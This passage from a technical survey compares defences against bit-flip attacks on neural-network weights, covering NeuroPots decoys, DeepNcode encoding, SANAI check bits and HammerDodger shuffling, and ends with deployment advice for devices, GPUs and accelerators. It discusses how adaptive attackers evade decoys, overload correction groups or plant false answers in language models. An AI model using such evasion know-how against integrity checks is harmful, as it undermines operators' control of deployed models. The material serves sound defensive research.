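A hardened model can fail with little warning, while a verified model can run on altered weights until the next check. Several designs are meant to avoid both problems by changing the model so that tampering is also easier to detect or repair.

### NeuroPots: decoy neurons

Progressive bit search looks for the weights that do the most harm when changed. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) exploit this by planting a few decoy neurons whose weights look especially harmful to change. If the attacker targets those weights, the defender only has to check the decoys.

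The defender picks a few neurons at random in about ten layers, multiplies each neuron's signal by a factor, usually 2 or 3, and divides the weights that carry the signal onwards by the same factor. Suppose a neuron sends a signal of 2 through a weight of 0.4, adding 0.8 to the next layer. Doubling the signal and halving the weight gives 4 × 0.2, which is still 0.8. But a bit flip that changes the weight by 1.28 now changes the next layer by 5.12 instead of 2.56. The weight's gradient also doubles, so the attacker's search is more likely to choose that weight.

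While the model runs, the system adds up the decoy weights in small groups and compares each sum with a stored one. If a sum is wrong, the system copies the original weights back from a TEE. A plain sum doesn't detect two changes that cancel out, but the decoys are so few that a stronger hash would add little overhead.

Repairing only the decoy weights is often enough to recover accuracy. In one attack on a VGG-16, 10 of the 13 flips hit decoy weights, and restoring those weights raised accuracy from 10.65% to 90.31%. The other three flips did little harm alone because they were selected to add to the damage from earlier flips.

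Liu and colleagues tested six 8-bit networks and detected every attack with the sums. They counted a model as repaired if its accuracy returned to within 3 points of the original. The table covers attackers who can flip only one bit per page of memory. This limit spreads the flips out and makes them harder to trap.

| What the attacker does | Flips needed on ResNet-20 | Attacks repaired, average of six networks |
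|---|---|---|
| Ignores the defence | 5 | 85.3% |
| Avoids the weights with the largest gradients | 17 | 76.3% |
| Avoids the most active neurons | 20 | 74.7% |
| Attacks only the most active neurons | 17 | 82.3% |
| Runs the search 50 times and avoids neurons it hits repeatedly | 19 | 80.7% |

An ordinary ResNet-20 took 16 flips to break, so the decoys make the model easier to break for an attacker who ignores them, which matters if the check fails to run. Informed attackers needed slightly more flips than on the ordinary model, and roughly a fifth to a quarter of their attacks did lasting damage. The system still raised an alarm in those cases, so an operator could reload a full clean copy, if one was kept.

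Accuracy fell by about 1.4 points on AlexNet and ResNet-34, and by between 0.1 and 1.9 points across all six networks. The 9.7% increase in running time that Yan and colleagues cite is for the small ResNet-20, which slowed the most. The other five slowed by 1.1% to 5.1%.

An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues add some hardening. They turn whole sensitive layers into decoys and halve the signals of other active neurons, so that flips there do less harm. An attacker who avoided both groups needed 243 flips on ResNet-20, compared with 14 on the ordinary model.

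*Crossfire* (2025), which proposes a defence for graph neural networks, argues that NeuroPots cannot detect changes outside the decoys or certify that a repair has restored the original model. NeuroPots would probably also miss CoarseHammer's flips in biases for the same reason. Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that choose weights by their gradients, which CoarseHammer doesn't use.

### DeepNcode: spacing the stored values apart

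A single bit flip can change an ordinary 4-bit weight from 5 to −3, because memory stores these values as 0101 and 1101. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) stores each weight as a longer string of bits, chosen so that likely changes take many flips. In its 7-bit code, 5 becomes 0101110 and −3 becomes 1010001, which differ in all seven bits.

Only 16 of the 128 possible 7-bit strings represent a weight, and any two of those differ in at least three places. Flipping one or two bits therefore always produces an invalid string, which the decoder can detect. The longer codes for 4-bit weights detect three flips. The codes for 8-bit weights detect two or three flips, depending on length. Memory use rises by 75% to 125% for 4-bit weights and by 50% to 75% for 8-bit weights. Accuracy doesn't change, and the model needs no retraining.

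DeepNcode uses error-correcting codes but, as described, does not correct errors. Correcting them would be risky. In the 7-bit code, 0 is 0000000 and −7 is 0110100, which differ in three bits. If an attacker flips two of those bits in a stored 0, the nearest valid string is the one for −7, so a decoder that corrected single-bit errors would flip the third and turn the weight into −7.

Velčický and colleagues report that attacks need 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips on average with 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many with 8-bit weights. But they ran the attacks on unprotected models and counted how many flips the same changes would take in the new code. An attacker who knew the code would choose changes that take fewer flips. For example, turning 0 into −8 takes seven flips in the 7-bit code, but turning it into −7 takes only three and does almost as much harm. The code guarantees only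 three or four flips per altered weight.

Decoding a 4-bit ResNet-20 takes about 37% as long as running it, so the team suggests decoding once every 1,000 inferences. They argue that Rowhammer is too slow to do enough damage between decodings, citing a rate of 0.31 flips per second. At that rate, the 36 flips in their example would take about two minutes, not the 11 seconds they give. But between decodings the processor presumably works from decoded weights. If those are in main memory, an attacker can flip their bits directly and the code offers no protection.

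### SANAI: repairing weights with hidden check bits

In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) repair flipped bits without using extra memory. They first flip bits in one layer at a time to find the layers where damage matters most. They then compute check bits for the top three or four bits of each weight in those layers and hide the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. SILK also hides check bits in weights, but it rejects altered data instead of repairing it.

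When SANAI protects four bits per weight, the stronger of its two codes adds 88 check bits to each group of 12 weights and can correct up to 12 flips per group. The lighter code adds 32 check bits to each group of 24 weights and can correct up to 4. If a group has more flips than its code can correct, the repair fails, and the decoder may even change the data to a wrong value. In a simpler circuit the team built, which corrects two flips per block, the decoder did this without flagging an error in 44% to 47% of blocks with too many flips.

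An attacker could therefore concentrate flips in one group, so SANAI uses a secret key to scatter neighbouring weights across groups. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, protected by the lighter code, was tested against the same 500 flips found by search, with and without scattering. Without it, one group received 14 flips, 22 groups were beyond repair, and accuracy was 10.1%. With scattering, no group received more than 3 flips and accuracy was 94.9%.

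SANAI also works well on language models. Ten flips in the top bits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights reduced its MMLU score from 71% to 27%, and SANAI fully restored it. It also fully repaired about 1.17 million such flips. Each weight has only one top bit, so an attack on top bits alone can put at most 12 flips in a group of 12 weights, which the stronger code can always correct. To overload a group, an attacker has to flip a second bit in some weight. On Qwen2-0.5B, an attacker who knew the grouping needed about 600 such errors to do as much damage as 26 flips did to the unprotected model. When the grouping was secret, SANAI repaired the damage at every level tested, up to 1,300 errors.

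These repairs apply only to the layers SANAI protects. SANAI can hide check bits in the remaining layers for at most about 48% of a model's weights. On ImageNet, it repaired every group in the protected tenth of a ResNet-18, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the 500 flips had also damaged the other layers. The language-model tests left out the embeddings and the output layer, so SANAI would have missed the changes made by the main version of TFL, which plants its false answers in the output layer.

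The team's most favourable results also assume that the layers holding the check bits stay undamaged. ResNet-18 scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10 when 12% of bits flipped in the protected layers only, and 89.3% when flips also hit the layers with the check bits. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity did not rise when 6% of its protected bits flipped, but in a separate test its MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the drop to storing some check bits in the protected layers.

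Nobody has yet reproduced these results, and the team does not claim that the key gives a cryptographic guarantee.

### HammerDodger: shuffling with a monitor

*HammerDodger*, by Gongye, Luo and colleagues, combines two simpler ideas. It repeatedly reorders the network's channels, so that a bit flip planned for one weight lands on another. The model gives the same answers if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. HammerDodger also monitors the model's output scores for signs of damage.

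Monitoring the output scores avoids a conflict between shuffling and hashing. Each shuffle changes the bytes in memory, so an ordinary hash check would raise an alarm every time. The output scores should stay the same, so the monitor can keep working. But like other checks on a model's behaviour, it is probably weak against targeted attacks.

### When combining helps

Hardening is useful alongside periodic checks because it limits the damage between a bit flip and its detection. With a check every ten seconds, a fast language model can produce hundreds of tokens before the system detects a flip. After 50 flips, an unprotected Llama-2-7B would produce nonsense until the next check. With RoR, its perplexity would barely change, so most of those tokens should still be usable.

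Verification stops bit flips from accumulating. Suppose a hardened model can tolerate 50 flips and an attacker causes 10 an hour. Without checks, the model fails after about five hours. If the operator checks every hour and reloads the weights after each alarm, the model never has more than about 10 flips at once.

*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) tests the combination directly. It trains networks to have fewer weights that cause serious harm when altered, then adds NeuroPots decoys. With the same number of decoys, an attacker needed twice as many bit flips to reduce accuracy by 10%. The defender could instead get the same protection with 60% to 80% fewer decoys, which take less time to check.

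Combining defences helps much less when both protect the same parameters. RoR and RADAR both cover the INT8 weights of the main layers, so using them together would leave scale factors and normalization weights exposed. A hash that includes those parameters would complement RoR better.

Some methods also work against each other. NeuroPots makes certain signals larger to attract bit flips, whereas RoR and QuaRot spread large signals out, so using both in the same layer would weaken the decoys. If a chip checks every block of weights before using it, hardening adds little protection and may still reduce accuracy.

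### Harden, quantize, then sign

The signature should come last, because it has to match the exact bytes that the model will use. If an operator signs a model and then quantizes it, rounding changes most of the weights and the check fails even though nobody has tampered with them. Hardening the model after signing also makes the check fail.

Hardening usually comes before quantization because methods such as binarization-aware training and RoR work on high-precision weights. Quantizing first would round the weights twice and lose more accuracy. A few methods, including DeepNcode and RREC, change how memory stores the quantized integers, so they have to come after quantization but before the signature.

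For a downloaded model, the operator should check the publisher's signature before changing anything, since otherwise they could harden and sign a model that someone had already altered. The hardened copy won't match the publisher's hashes, so the operator then needs to create a new signature for it and keep a clean backup.

ObfusBFA makes fingerprint checks harder because it rearranges the model about every ten minutes. Hashing whatever is in memory after each rearrangement could give altered weights a valid signature. It is safer to build each arrangement from the clean backup and hash it before use.

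SANAI's check bits tolerate fine-tuning better than a hash does. On two image classifiers, they had no errors after ten rounds of fine-tuning at the lower learning rates tested. But they cover only the top few bits of each protected weight, so they cannot show that the whole model is intact. To use both methods, an operator should embed the check bits first and then hash the resulting model. If the hash check still fails after a repair, some damage remains and the operator should reload the model.

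### A fixed image classifier on a small device without a TEE

Without a TEE, the device has nowhere safe to keep a key or secret arrangement, so RADAR, SANAI and ObfusBFA lose most of their protection. NeuroPots also needs secure storage for its backup weights. An ordinary SHA-256 check works without secrets, as long as an attacker cannot change the reference hash or the checking code.

Velčický and colleagues point out that small devices typically keep programs in flash memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. The best choice for these devices is therefore to store the weights, the hash and the checking code in write-protected flash, hash the working copy regularly, and reload it from flash if the hashes don't match. The hash should cover biases and scale factors as well as weights. If the device can hash 50 MB per second, checking a 3.5 MB network takes 0.07 seconds, so a check every ten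 seconds would use 0.7% of the processor's time.

Binarization is worth adding if the device needs a smaller model anyway. Otherwise the accuracy loss is hard to justify. DeepNcode keeps the accuracy but needs extra memory, which a small device may not have.

The device can still give wrong answers between checks, which may be unacceptable if it controls something dangerous. An attacker with physical access might also interfere with the check. If the classifier is a compiled program, the device should either run it directly from flash or use BitShield to protect its instructions.

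### An open-weight language model on shared graphics hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model and work out in advance which bit flips would be harmful. If other customers use the same graphics card, one of them may be able to cause those flips. The operator should first switch on ECC, or choose a card with HBM, on which GPUThor found no flips.

The operator should then rotate the model with QuaRot or RoR, quantize it, and hash all the parameters on the GPU every few seconds, reloading them if the hash doesn't match. Neither method relies on a secret rotation, so both suit a model whose weights are public. QuaRot is a reasonable default if the operator already uses it for compression. Otherwise RoR is better because the model processes prompts faster with it.

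SANAI could eventually replace some of the reloading, but it needs a key that other users of the machine can't read. Also, its published speed results come from a small hardware checker that only detects errors, so they don't show how quickly a graphics card could repair a large language model.

This setup leaves the KV cache and shared libraries exposed. Rotation has not been shown to stop targeted attacks, so a planted false answer could reach users before the next check. An attacker who takes control of the machine could disable the check, so customers with sensitive workloads should not share a card.

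### An accelerator with a new memory controller

A designer who can change the memory controller should put most of the effort into verification. SILK suits language models that read their weights in order, while ordinary MACs on small blocks are better for programs that jump around in memory. The same verification circuit can protect scale factors, program code and the KV cache, and no hardening method covers all three.

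The chip also needs a way to recover from errors, or an attacker could stop it by causing them repeatedly. *CSI:Rowhammer*, by Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues, proposes a memory design that checks data with a fast MAC and calls a software repair routine when the check fails. In principle, such a routine can try flipping bits back until the MAC matches. A 64-byte block has 512 possible single flips, about 131,000 possible pairs and about 22 million possible triples, so this is practical for only a few flips. If more bits have flipped, the system should reload the block from a clean copy.

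The controller can also use an error-correcting code for quick repairs, but it should check the MAC after the correction. Otherwise a wrong correction could reach the model unnoticed.

Hardening adds little protection to this design, so the designer can leave it out and keep the model's full accuracy. The remaining risks are a stolen key, a model that was malicious before anyone signed it, and an attacker who causes errors faster than the system can repair them. Making a new chip also adds cost and delay.
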